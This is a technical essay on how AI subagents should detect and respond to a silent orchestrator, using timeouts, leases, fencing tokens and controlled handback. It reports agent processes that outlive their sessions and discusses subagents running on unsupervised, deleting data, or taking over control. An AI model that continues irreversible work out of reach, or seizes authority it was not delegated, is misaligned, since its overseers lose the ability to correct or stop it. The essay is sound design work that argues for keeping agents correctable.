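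Several reports describe processes that outlive whatever started them. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* describes Claude Code subagents that keep running after the parent session crashes or exits, and that use a lot of memory as they pile up. The page is a weak source because it attributes the problem to the configuration of OpenClaw, a different product, but it links to an entry in Claude Code's own issue tracker. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user reports that commands started by an agent kept using a lot of CPU time after Cursor closed.

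Crashed or killed agents can hold resources after their processes are gone. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.187* describes killed agents that left locked entries for their worktrees (separate working copies of a git repository). In OpenClaw, a run with no recorded end and no verifiable owner can count as active for two hours, or longer if its own time limit is longer. By default, a session can have only five active subagents, so a few dead ones could take most of the slots.

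The leftover processes kept running because they had no way to detect that their parent was gone, not because a detector was wrong. A subagent that never suspects its orchestrator misses every crash for as long as it runs, which may be acceptable for a 40-minute job and very wasteful for one that never ends.

### The odds of a crash after a given silence

To weigh these costs, the designer needs the odds that a silent orchestrator has crashed. Let r be the rate at which orchestrators crash, and let S(t) be the chance that a live orchestrator stays silent for at least t seconds after its last signal. If the subagent has heard nothing for t seconds, there are two possible histories:

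- The orchestrator is still running and has not yet sent anything. The chance of this is exp(−rt) × S(t), the chance of no crash in t seconds multiplied by the chance of a silence that long.
- The orchestrator crashed at some earlier moment u and had sent nothing before that. The chance of a crash within a tiny interval du around u is r × exp(−ru) × du, and the chance of silence until then is S(u). After the crash, silence is certain. Adding this up over every u from 0 to t gives an integral.

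The odds of a crash are the second chance divided by the first:

odds(t) = [∫ from 0 to t of r·exp(−ru)·S(u) du] / [exp(−rt)·S(t)]

The formula assumes that crashes happen at a constant rate, that a slow orchestrator is no more likely to crash than a fast one, and that nothing arrives after a crash. It also assumes that S(t) covers every reason for a live orchestrator to be silent, including rate limits, suspended machines and network failures.

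METR's overloaded programs violate the second assumption. After hours of timeouts, the system killed them because they had run out of memory. Their slowness was a warning sign of a real crash, so the formula would have underestimated the odds of a crash.

### When to act

Let F be the cost of acting on a false suspicion and M the cost of failing to act on a real crash. If p is the chance of a crash, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and not acting costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

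odds(t) > F / M

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the subagent should act once a crash is more likely than not. If a false suspicion is 100 times as harmful as a missed crash, it should wait until the odds of a crash are 100 to 1, or about 99%.

Variant B, in which the orchestrator signals only between model turns, shows how long that takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the orchestrator crashes once per 100 hours of running, or in about one 40-minute job in 150. Signals arrive every 20 seconds on average, so 100 hours contain 18,000 gaps between signals.

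The simplest assumption is that silences are exponential, meaning that a live orchestrator is equally likely to signal in the next second however long it has already been silent. Then S(t) = exp(−t/20), and the formula reduces to almost exactly:

odds(t) = (exp(t/20) − 1) / 18,000

If a false suspicion is as bad as a missed crash, the subagent should act after about 196 seconds of silence. If it is 100 times as bad, the subagent should act after about 288 seconds. The wait grows by only 92 seconds because every further 20 seconds of silence multiplies the odds of a crash by about 2.7. Cassandra's default phi threshold of 8 would take 368 seconds to reach here, which suits a false suspicion roughly 5,600 times as bad as a missed crash.

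A live orchestrator would produce a 196-second gap about once in 18,000 gaps, or once in 150 jobs. With a 196-second timeout, the subagent would falsely suspect the orchestrator about as often as the orchestrator crashes.

### When long silences are common

The answer changes a lot if live orchestrators occasionally go silent for a very long time. Suppose S(t) = (1 + t/20)^−2. The average silence is still 20 seconds and most silences are shorter than before, but the rare long ones are much longer, so the distribution is called heavy-tailed. The table shows the chance of a crash under each assumption, with the same crash rate.

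| Silence so far | Exponential silences | Heavy-tailed silences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 2 minutes | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes | 99.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 minutes | Over 99.99% | 4.9% |
| 44 minutes | Over 99.99% | About 50% |

With heavy-tailed silences, the subagent should wait about 44 minutes if a false suspicion and a missed crash are equally bad, and about 7.2 hours if a false suspicion is 100 times as bad. Doubling the length of a long silence multiplies the odds of a crash by about four, so raising them a hundredfold requires waiting about ten times as long. The job takes 40 minutes, so a subagent following this rule would always finish before its wait ran out.

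A designer who assumes that silences are exponentially distributed when they are heavy-tailed will choose a timeout that is far too short. With a 196-second timeout, the subagent would falsely suspect the orchestrator about once per job, while real crashes occur once in 150 jobs. When the timeout expired, the odds that the orchestrator had crashed would be about 1 to 170, but the designer would believe they were even.

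The crash rate affects the wait less than the distribution of silence lengths does, though its effect is larger in the heavy-tailed case. If orchestrators crash ten times as often, the wait at equal costs falls from 196 seconds to 150 seconds under the exponential assumption, and from 44 minutes to about 14 minutes under the heavy-tailed one.

### How long live orchestrators stay silent

One way to tell which assumption is closer to reality is to compare the 99th percentile of response times, which one call in a hundred exceeds, with the median. The 99th percentile is about 6.6 times the median for any exponential distribution and about 22 times the median for the heavy-tailed distribution above.

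In a blog post on model latency, Pan (2026) gives a median of 0.8 seconds and a 99th percentile of 28 seconds, a ratio of 35. These numbers seem to be illustrative rather than measured. Pan argues that the length of a model's answer has a heavy-tailed distribution and that response time grows with length. The unsourced response times in *AGNT2* imply a ratio of roughly 25.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues measured their slowest model at 370.6 seconds in a round of competition mathematics. If silences were exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, about one in 110 million would last that long, compared with about one in 380 under the heavy-tailed assumption. Competition mathematics is harder than most orchestration, so the average silence there would be above 20 seconds, but an orchestrator that sometimes faces a hard decision could easily have turns of about 370 seconds.

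These figures don't show how rare the longest silences are. The 196-second threshold depends on silences that occur once in 18,000, and a 99th percentile gives little information about those. A designer would need logs from about 150 jobs to expect even one, and many more to estimate how often they happen.

Some silences are also unrelated to the model's speed. In Claude Code's unattended retry mode, an agent that reaches a usage limit waits for it to reset. One limit covers a five-hour window, so a healthy agent could be silent for hours. In October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that ends the request if the reset is too far away.

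Marcus's pace check cannot solve this problem either. It returns a task to the pool only if the silence exceeds 1.5 times the agent's median gap between progress updates. According to the documentation, this removes the trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms. But if gaps are exponentially distributed, about 35% of them exceed 1.5 times the median, whatever the agent's speed. The check adjusts to an agent's typical gap, but the longest gaps cause false suspicions, so Marcus relies mostly on its minimum waits of 75 to 150 seconds to prevent them.

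Limiting how long a live orchestrator can stay silent is more effective than estimating how long it will. Since April 2026, a Claude Code subagent that stalls in the middle of a model's answer fails with an error after ten minutes instead of hanging. If an orchestrator had the same limit on each turn and always sent a signal when a turn ended or failed, S(t) would drop to zero after ten minutes, even with the heavy-tailed distribution, and a longer silence would mean a crash.

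In practice, a few other causes of long gaps remain. If one gap in 100,000 came from a machine suspended for longer than ten minutes, then just after the limit the odds that the orchestrator had crashed would be about 5 to 1, compared with 1 to 19 without the limit.

### Costs that grow by the minute

The rule that compares the odds with F / M assigns each mistake a fixed loss. It also compares acting now with never acting, although the subagent can wait a little longer and then decide again. When losses grow by the minute, the designer has a stopping problem, which involves deciding at each moment whether waiting another second is worth the added loss.

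Suppose the subagent costs 10 cents a minute to run, a false suspicion costs $1, and a missed crash costs only the money wasted until the subagent stops. Signals cease at 18:00, and the lengths of silences are exponentially distributed. Three minutes later, 19 minutes of work remain, so continuing to the end could waste at most $1.90. Under the rule for one-off costs, the subagent would act once the odds of a crash reached 1 to 1.9, which happens after about 183 seconds of silence.

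But acting then would be a mistake, because the orchestrator still has about a 65% chance of being alive. If it is alive, it has roughly a one-in-20 chance of sending a signal in the next second, which would save the subagent from a $1 error. On average, waiting one more second therefore saves about 3 cents and costs less than a tenth of a cent.

To find the right moment, let c be the cost of each second after an unnoticed crash, and let h(t) be the rate at which a live orchestrator's silence ends after it has lasted t seconds. The subagent should act when:

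odds(t) × c > h(t) × F

The left side is the harm of waiting another second and the right side is the benefit, both divided by the chance that the orchestrator is alive. With exponential silences, h(t) is always 1/20. With heavy-tailed silences it is 2 / (20 + t), which falls as the silence lengthens, so after ten minutes a live orchestrator has about one chance in 310 of signalling in the next second. In both cases the odds of a crash keep rising while h(t) stays constant or falls, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again.

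| Costs | Wait with exponential silences | Wait with heavy-tailed silences |
|---|---|---|
| One-off costs, equal | 196 seconds | 44 minutes |
| One-off costs, false suspicion 100 times as expensive | 288 seconds | 7.2 hours |
| $1 for a false suspicion, 10 cents a minute after a crash | 264 seconds | 34 minutes |
| $1 for a false suspicion, $10 a minute after a crash | 172 seconds | 7 minutes |

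The third row applies to a subagent that wastes only its own running costs. If silences are heavy-tailed, it should finish the job, because only 22 minutes remain. The fourth row might apply if each further minute of work moved records that somebody would later have to find and restore.

F can also rise during the job as unsaved work builds up. Marcus extends its wait from 80 seconds to 150 as a task progresses, but cuts it to 75 seconds once the task is more than three-quarters complete, to catch final stalls quickly. The shorter wait would be a poor choice for an agent with a lot of unsaved work, but it does less harm in Marcus because the next agent can pick up whatever the previous one committed to its branch.

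### Stopping early or carrying on

Designers disagree about what a subagent should do by default when it loses contact. OpenClaw's subagents outlive their parent's turn, and in Anthropic's *agent view*, a screen for managing several Claude Code sessions, a session keeps running after the user closes the screen. Both systems cancel work only on a clear instruction. When someone explicitly stops a parent run in OpenClaw, the platform also cancels its subagents and their descendants. When Claude Code exits, it kills background commands that are still running 1.5 seconds after it signals them to stop.

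The subagent has good reason to carry on when the only loss is running costs. If the subagent in the example never stops early, it wastes money only in the one job in 150 where the orchestrator crashes. The crash comes halfway through on average, so the average waste is $2 in such a job, or about 1.3 cents per job overall. A 264-second timeout would save about one cent of that if the lengths of silences are exponentially distributed. If they are heavy-tailed, the same timeout would cause about 0.6 false suspicions per job, costing 60 cents.

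The work of a subagent that finishes while its orchestrator is down may also be useful, because OpenClaw can deliver a result after the parent's turn has ended, and a suspended delivery expires only after seven days. Stopping can also make an outage worse, because one broken connection would make every sibling subagent stop at once.

The best argument for stopping early does not depend on whether the orchestrator has crashed. When a subagent is cut off, nobody can correct or cancel its work. A customer might withdraw permission to move their records, and the live orchestrator would send a stop instruction that never arrives. Every minute of silence then carries a risk, whether or not the orchestrator is running. If that risk costs d per second while the orchestrator is alive, the subagent should act when:

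odds(t) × c + d > h(t) × F

When the lengths of silences are heavy-tailed, a live orchestrator that has been silent for five minutes has about one chance in 160 of signalling in the next second. With F, the cost of a false suspicion, at $1, waiting is worth about 38 cents a minute at that point. If being out of reach costs more than that, the subagent should already have stopped waiting, even if orchestrators never crashed.

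Another reason to stop is that stopping does limited harm, which the designer can reduce, for example by having the subagent save its progress after every batch. The harm from carrying on may have no limit. METR's guide uses similar reasoning to recommend a controlled restart for its overloaded programs, even though they were still alive, because hours of failing calls followed by a forced kill would waste more.

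People who favor stopping and people who favor carrying on mostly have different work in mind. If each minute after a crash costs $10, never stopping costs the example subagent about $1.33 per job, and stopping after seven minutes of silence reduces that to about 71 cents, even when silences are heavy-tailed. At 10 cents a minute, any such limit costs more than it saves. Carrying on is therefore the better default for work that the task message fully describes and that somebody can discard or repeat cheaply. Stopping is better before a step that depends on up-to-date permission, or whose damage grows while nobody is watching.

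A single job can include steps that are easy to undo, such as copying a batch into the new database, and steps that may not be, such as deleting the originals from the old one. The subagent usually can't tell from its task message how much harm a wrong guess about the orchestrator would do at each step, but the orchestrator or its designer can estimate this and write a limit for each step into the task. For example, the task might allow the subagent to keep copying without contact until the job ends, but to delete nothing after two minutes of silence.

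## Acting on a suspicion that may be wrong

At 18:25 in variant A, after 25 seconds without a heartbeat, the subagent's detector adds the orchestrator to its list of suspects. The subagent cannot confirm this suspicion over the network, so whatever it does next has to be acceptable even if the orchestrator is alive. A designer can limit the subagent to actions that are harmless if the suspicion is false, let it stop the orchestrator so that the suspicion becomes true, or have it act on something other than the suspicion.

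### Treating a suspicion as a hint

Chandra and Toueg want programs to treat a failure detector's output as an imperfect "hint" about which processes have crashed. A false suspicion then doesn't change what any process must do. Their example is atomic broadcast, which requires all processes to deliver the same messages in the same order. Even if every other process permanently suspects a correct process P, P must still deliver the same messages in the same order as the rest, and the rest must deliver whatever P sends.

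As in the siblings' vote, a malfunctioning detector can delay or stop the processes, but it cannot make them do anything wrong, such as delivering messages out of order.

A subagent can meet the same standard if it uses suspicion only to decide when to pause, ask a question or stop waiting. Pausing on suspicion is safe, but if the subagent's rule is to delete the original records on suspicion without waiting for approval, a few late heartbeats are enough to cause permanent harm. The designer can test for this by swapping in a detector that raises and withdraws suspicions at random. The job may then take far longer or never finish, but no customer record should go missing or appear twice.

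Chandra and Toueg point out that programs built this way can use short timeouts, close to the average delay rather than the worst case, because a mistake only causes delay. A subagent gains less from this than siblings holding a vote, because no other orchestrator takes over automatically. If the subagent pauses after the orchestrator has really crashed, it waits forever unless a person or a restarted orchestrator looks for its work.

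### Making the suspicion true

*Using Process Groups to Implement Failure Detection in Asynchronous Environments* (Ricciardi and Birman, 1991) describes the approach taken by Isis, an early toolkit for programs that run as groups of cooperating processes. If the detector suspects a live process, a membership protocol removes that process from all its groups, which in effect forces it to crash. The application cannot tell a forced crash from a real one, so the detector looks perfect to it. But each premature timeout removes a working process, and Chandra and Toueg note that too many can shut the system down. Isis therefore needed timeouts close to the worst-case delay, and at the time these timeouts were longer than 10 seconds.

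Sabel and Marzullo give a simple protocol that works the same way:

1. A process that suspects the orchestrator sends "the orchestrator has failed" to every process, including itself and the orchestrator.
2. Any other process that receives this message starts to suspect the orchestrator too, and sends the message on.
3. If the orchestrator receives it, the orchestrator crashes itself.
4. A process declares the orchestrator failed once it has the message from enough processes.

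The last step prevents two processes from declaring each other failed, which could never happen if every detection followed a real crash. The protocol assumes a limit on the number of crashes, including the ones it causes. If the limit is two, it needs at least five processes, and a process must have the message from three of them, including itself, before it declares another failed.

Sabel and Marzullo prove that no process inside such a system can distinguish it from a system in which detections are always correct, though someone outside might be able to. In their example of electing a leader, a new leader can start work before the old one receives the message telling it to crash, so for a while there are two. No process can discover this, but a customer who got an email from each leader could.

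Falcon, a failure detector for data centres, makes sure that a suspected component has stopped by killing it before reporting the failure. Leners, Wu and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network*. Falcon places monitoring modules, called spies, in four layers: the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. Each spy has one part inside the layer it monitors and another in the layer below, and the lower part can kill the monitored layer.

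If an application stops responding, Falcon's monitoring component in the operating system, called a spy, looks for it in the list of running processes. If the process is gone, the spy reports it as down. If it is still there, the spy kills it, checks every 5 milliseconds until it has disappeared, and only then reports it as down. Falcon tries to kill the smallest layer it can, to avoid shutting down a whole machine because one program is stuck. In its designers' tests, Falcon detected 99% of crashes within several hundred milliseconds, while existing detectors took 10 to 100 times as long.

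### Why a subagent can seldom force its orchestrator out

Falcon works where one organisation controls every machine and can change the software on it. The subagent in the example runs on a different machine from the orchestrator, and its credentials may give it access only to the two databases. It has no component in the layer below the orchestrator that could kill the orchestrator or confirm that it is dead.

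Greater access would not solve the problem, because an order to kill the orchestrator has to cross the same network that may have dropped the heartbeats. When the network splits, Falcon waits for the network to recover. Leners and colleagues consider that acceptable, since a split in a data centre probably disrupts most other services anyway. But a cut connection with both sides still running is one of the main cases the subagent has to handle.

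If a designer programs the orchestrator to shut itself down whenever a subagent declares it failed, one subagent with an overloaded processor or a faulty connection could leave every sibling without direction. That subagent would also remove the one agent that could correct or stop it. Delegating work to a subagent does not normally give it the right to shut down the orchestrator.

When an orchestrator suspects a subagent, forcing it out is normal, since an orchestrator is usually allowed to stop its subagents. But if the network between them fails, the orchestrator can neither hear from the subagent nor stop it. It then can't tell whether the subagent is still writing to the customer records, so it can't safely give them to another agent. Leners and colleagues mention a remedy in passing. The network switch can run a timer that disconnects a machine unless regular messages keep resetting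 it. An observer that has stopped sending those messages can treat the machine as cut off once the timer must have run out. This works even if no message gets through during the failure, because the switch already has the rule.

### Asking whether the permission is still current

A lease applies the same idea to permissions. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. The paper uses leases for file caches, in which a client keeps a copy of a server's file. During the lease, say 10 seconds, the server lets nobody change the file without the client's approval. If the server cannot reach the client, it waits until the lease runs out and then allows the change. The client stops relying on its copy when the lease ends unless it has renewed the lease, so neither side needs to know whether the other has crashed.

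Suppose the orchestrator gives the subagent a 60-second lease on its range of customer records, and the subagent requests a renewal every 20 seconds. The subagent may write only while the lease is current, and the orchestrator does not give the range to anyone else until the lease has expired. If the orchestrator goes silent, the subagent can't tell whether it has crashed, but it can tell from its own clock whether it may still write.

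The two clocks need not show the same time of day. If the server states the lease as a duration, Gray and Cheriton require only that the clocks' drift has a known limit. If the orchestrator's clock runs fast or the subagent's runs slow, the orchestrator may reassign the records while the subagent still treats them as its own. The opposite errors only make the subagent stop early, which wastes a little time.

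Suppose each clock may gain or lose up to 1%, ten thousand times Lamport's figure for a typical crystal clock. An orchestrator with a fast clock counts 60 seconds in about 59.4 real seconds. A subagent with a slow clock must therefore stop by the time its own clock has counted 60 × 0.99 / 1.01, or about 58.8 seconds.

When the subagent starts counting also matters. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the grant takes to arrive, but that time has no limit in an asynchronous network. The subagent can avoid the problem by counting from when it sent its request, because the orchestrator cannot have granted the lease before then. The table shows the worst case for the two clocks.

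| Time into the job | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:59 | The subagent asks for a renewal and starts counting |
| 18:00 | The orchestrator grants 60 seconds and starts its own count; the reply arrives at once |
| 18:19 and 18:39 | The subagent asks again and gets no reply |
| 18:58.4 at the latest | The subagent has counted 58.8 seconds and stops writing |
| 18:59.4 at the earliest | The orchestrator has counted 60 seconds and may reassign the records |

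If the subagent counted a full 60 seconds on its slow clock, it could still be writing at 18:59.6. Counting from the arrival of the reply would be much worse, because if the reply took 40 seconds, the subagent would go on writing until 19:40. With the correct rule, the same reply leaves it about 18 seconds of permission to write, and a reply that takes a minute leaves it none. A slow network therefore shortens the time the subagent may write but does not break the promise.

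The clock also has to keep running while the machine sleeps, and some system clocks don't. If a subagent's clock stopped during a ten-minute sleep, the subagent would leave those ten minutes out when it calculated the age of its lease.

A lease also limits the damage when a stop instruction gets lost. An orchestrator that cannot reach the subagent can refuse to renew the lease, and the permission expires within a minute. However, every outage of about a minute also stops the work, even when both sides are healthy. A longer lease would let work continue through more outages, but after a real loss the orchestrator would have to wait longer before reassigning the records.

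The lease protects the records only if its holder also obeys it. Marcus keeps what it calls a lease for every task it assigns, but its agents don't need to know about these leases. When a lease expires, only the server's record changes, so an agent that was merely slow keeps working.

### Frozen between the check and the write

Suppose the subagent checks its clock at 18:40, finds 18 seconds left and prepares to delete a batch of originals. Its machine then freezes until 20:00. When it wakes, it sends the deletion, although the orchestrator may have given the records to another subagent at about 19:00. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes the same failure in a program that pauses to reclaim unused memory, does not notice that its lock has timed out, and may go ahead with its write. Checking the clock again just before the write shortens the dangerous interval but does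 not remove it, because a machine can freeze between any two instructions. The network can also delay a write that the subagent sent before its time ran out.

The database therefore has to do the final check. The usual method is a fencing token, a number that goes up with each new grant. Every write carries its writer's number, and the database rejects any write with a number lower than the highest it has seen. If the subagent holds grant 7 and its replacement holds grant 8, the database rejects the subagent's writes once it has seen one from the replacement. Hazelcast describes the same process for its own locks, where a paused client wakes and sends a late write, and the storage service rejects it. The documentation for etcd, a data store that many systems use for coordination, comes with two small programs that reproduce the failure and the fix.

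If the late write arrives before the database has recorded the number 8, the database still accepts it. The replacement should therefore record its number in the database before reading which batches are already there. Then either the old write arrives early enough for the replacement to find it, or the database rejects it. The database also has to compare the numbers and make the change in a single transaction.

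Some actions go through services that don't reject outdated requests. An email service, for example, will usually send whatever it receives, so a lease or token on the subagent's side can't rule out a late message to a customer. A designer should keep such actions out of the subagent's task or accept that a late one may occasionally happen.

### Did the last batch arrive?

If the network fails at 18:00, the subagent may also be waiting for the database to confirm a batch. The write may have succeeded and the confirmation been lost, or the write may never have arrived. As with the orchestrator, the subagent can't tell which happened, but here it can usually check for the batch once the database is reachable again.

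Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Agents running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite did two tasks in a simulator. They had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message in the first, and record an invoice in the second. The simulator made some actions time out after the agent had sent them, applied others only in part, and temporarily hid some completed changes from the agent. Some agents were instructed to retry immediately after an error. The others ran behind a wrapper of ordinary code that checked the actual state first and retried only if the action had not taken effect.

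At the highest fault rate, the agents that retried immediately repeated an action in 72% of runs on the customer task and 76% on the invoice task. With the wrapper, they did so in 20% of runs on both. Each combination of task, fault rate and method had only 25 runs, all on one model in a simulator. By the paper's own figures, the reduction misses the usual 5% significance threshold in two of the six settings, though the paper calls it significant in all of them.

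In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues compared agents that retried after a check with agents that checked but never retried. Those that never retried finished about 80% of tasks and repeated an action in about 20% of runs, while those that retried finished about 72% and repeated an action in about 28%. The difference is small, but not retrying suits a subagent that has lost contact. If the batch is missing, the subagent can record that and leave the retry to whoever continues the job.

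A write may still arrive after a check finds nothing, because it may have been in transit. Mansoor and colleagues therefore attach a key to each action, which lets a database that supports such keys apply repeated requests only once. They compute the key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and the approximate time. This would fail in a handover, because a replacement agent acting ten minutes later would compute a different key for the same batch. In the example, the key should depend only on the job and the batch number.

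### Four steps for the 40-minute job

These pieces give the subagent a graded response. In this example, each batch takes 10 seconds to copy, and the subagent deletes a batch's originals after checking the copies. The lease runs from the request at 17:59, so it ends just before 18:58 by the subagent's clock.

| From | What the subagent does | Cost if the orchestrator is alive |
|---|---|---|
| 18:25 | Keeps copying but deletes no originals | A list of deletions to catch up on |
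| 18:47 | Starts no new batch | Idle time until contact returns |
| 18:58 | Saves its state and reports | One report that nobody needed |
| 28:00 | Ends | A new subagent has to start from the saved state |

At 18:25 the lease is still current, so the subagent is allowed to keep deleting. It holds back because a stop instruction could be on its way, a deletion may be impossible to undo, and waiting does very little harm. Copying is easier to reverse, as long as the subagent labels each copy with its batch number so that somebody can find and remove it.

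The subagent starts no new batch after 18:47 because the batch might not finish before the lease ends. If a batch is still running when the lease ends because the database is slow, the subagent cancels the transaction, and if it gets no confirmation, it marks the batch as doubtful. This assumes that the orchestrator may reassign the records once the lease expires. If the task guarantees that nobody else will touch them, the lease can cover only the deletions, and the copying can continue to the end of the job.

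The report should let someone unfamiliar with the work take over. It lists the confirmed batches, the doubtful one, the postponed deletions, the number of the last grant and the time of the last heartbeat. Marcus creates a similar record when it takes a task back from an agent. The record includes the previous agent's name, its progress, the time spent, the reason for the recovery, and the branch that holds its work, with instructions for merging it. If the next agent starts within 24 hours, it receives the record with the task. A copy also stays on the task board.

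The subagent should write its report somewhere that a new orchestrator or a person can read it, because nobody can reach a file on the subagent's own disk if its machine is cut off. The subagent doesn't need a lease to write there, since nobody else does. If the task names a person to contact, the subagent should notify them too.

After that, it listens for the orchestrator without making any model calls. The ten-minute limit in the table is a tradeoff, and a longer limit would suit a subagent that takes a lot of work to restart. When the time is up, the subagent closes its database connections and releases any locks so that they don't get in the way of the next agent. It should do this even if the orchestrator still seems likely to be alive, because the saved report now holds everything the orchestrator would need from it.

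### Handing back control

Suppose the network recovers at 20:00 and a heartbeat arrives. The subagent should not simply resume, because the heartbeat may be old and the orchestrator may have changed its plans during the silence. It hands back control as follows:

1. The subagent sends a question with a new number and waits for a reply that repeats it.
2. When the reply arrives, it takes the orchestrator off its list of suspects.
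3. It reports what it has done, what it has left undone and which batch is in doubt.
4. The orchestrator renews the lease under a new number, says that another agent now has the records, or cancels the work.
5. The subagent does as it is told, and carries out the postponed deletions only if the orchestrator confirms them.

Chandra and Toueg call the second step repentance. A repentant detector eventually stops suspecting a process after it learns that the suspicion was a mistake. Without this requirement, a detector could suspect every process once, never withdraw the suspicions, and still count as making few mistakes.

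The reply should also show whether the orchestrator has restarted. Falcon gives each layer a counter that rises with every restart and treats a restarted program as a new one, since it may have lost part of its memory. A subagent that sees a higher count should send its task message along with its report, in case the orchestrator no longer remembers the job.

By 20:00 the orchestrator may have reassigned the records. If it has, the subagent that wrongly suspected it of crashing is no longer in charge of them, and should give its report to the new holder, whose grant has the higher number, and then end.

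If contact returns only after 28:00, the subagent no longer exists and cannot hand anything back. The orchestrator reads the report and launches a new subagent, which first checks the doubtful batch.

### What taking over would need

Suspicion alone cannot justify a subagent acting as orchestrator instead of ending, whether by directing its siblings or launching new subagents. If the old orchestrator is alive behind a cut connection, it still has its credentials, and some siblings may still be receiving its instructions. Two siblings could also take over at the same time.

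Even proof that the orchestrator has crashed does not settle who should replace it. The orchestrator got its authority from a person or from the system that launched it, and it gave the subagent only the part its task required. Someone entitled to choose a successor has to do so, preferably before the crash.

Backup servers face the technical part of this problem whenever they replace a main server. *Quorum-Based Perfect Failure Detection Service* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2009) lists this kind of replacement among the uses of perfect failure detection, along with lock services. It also proves that if the servers providing the detection can crash and recover while the service is running, they need storage that survives a crash.

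For AI agents, a group of coordinating servers could grant the orchestrator a lease of its own, with a fencing number. Suppose the orchestrator holds number 3. If it fails to renew, the servers wait for the lease to expire and then grant a lease with number 4 to a standby that the system's owner named in advance. The databases and the subagents then reject anything that carries number 3. The standby has to wait another 60 seconds before it reassigns any records, because the old orchestrator may have renewed a subagent's lease just before losing its own. Similarly, in Gray and Cheriton's design, a restarted file server delays all changes for the length of the longest lease it ever granted, so it only has to remember that length.

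A subagent in such a system never has to work out whether the old orchestrator has crashed. When an agent claims to be the new orchestrator, the subagent asks the servers which number is current and obeys the agent that holds it. If the owner has named the subagent as the standby, it may apply for the lease as soon as it suspects a crash. A false suspicion does no harm, because the servers reject the application as long as the old orchestrator keeps renewing the lease.
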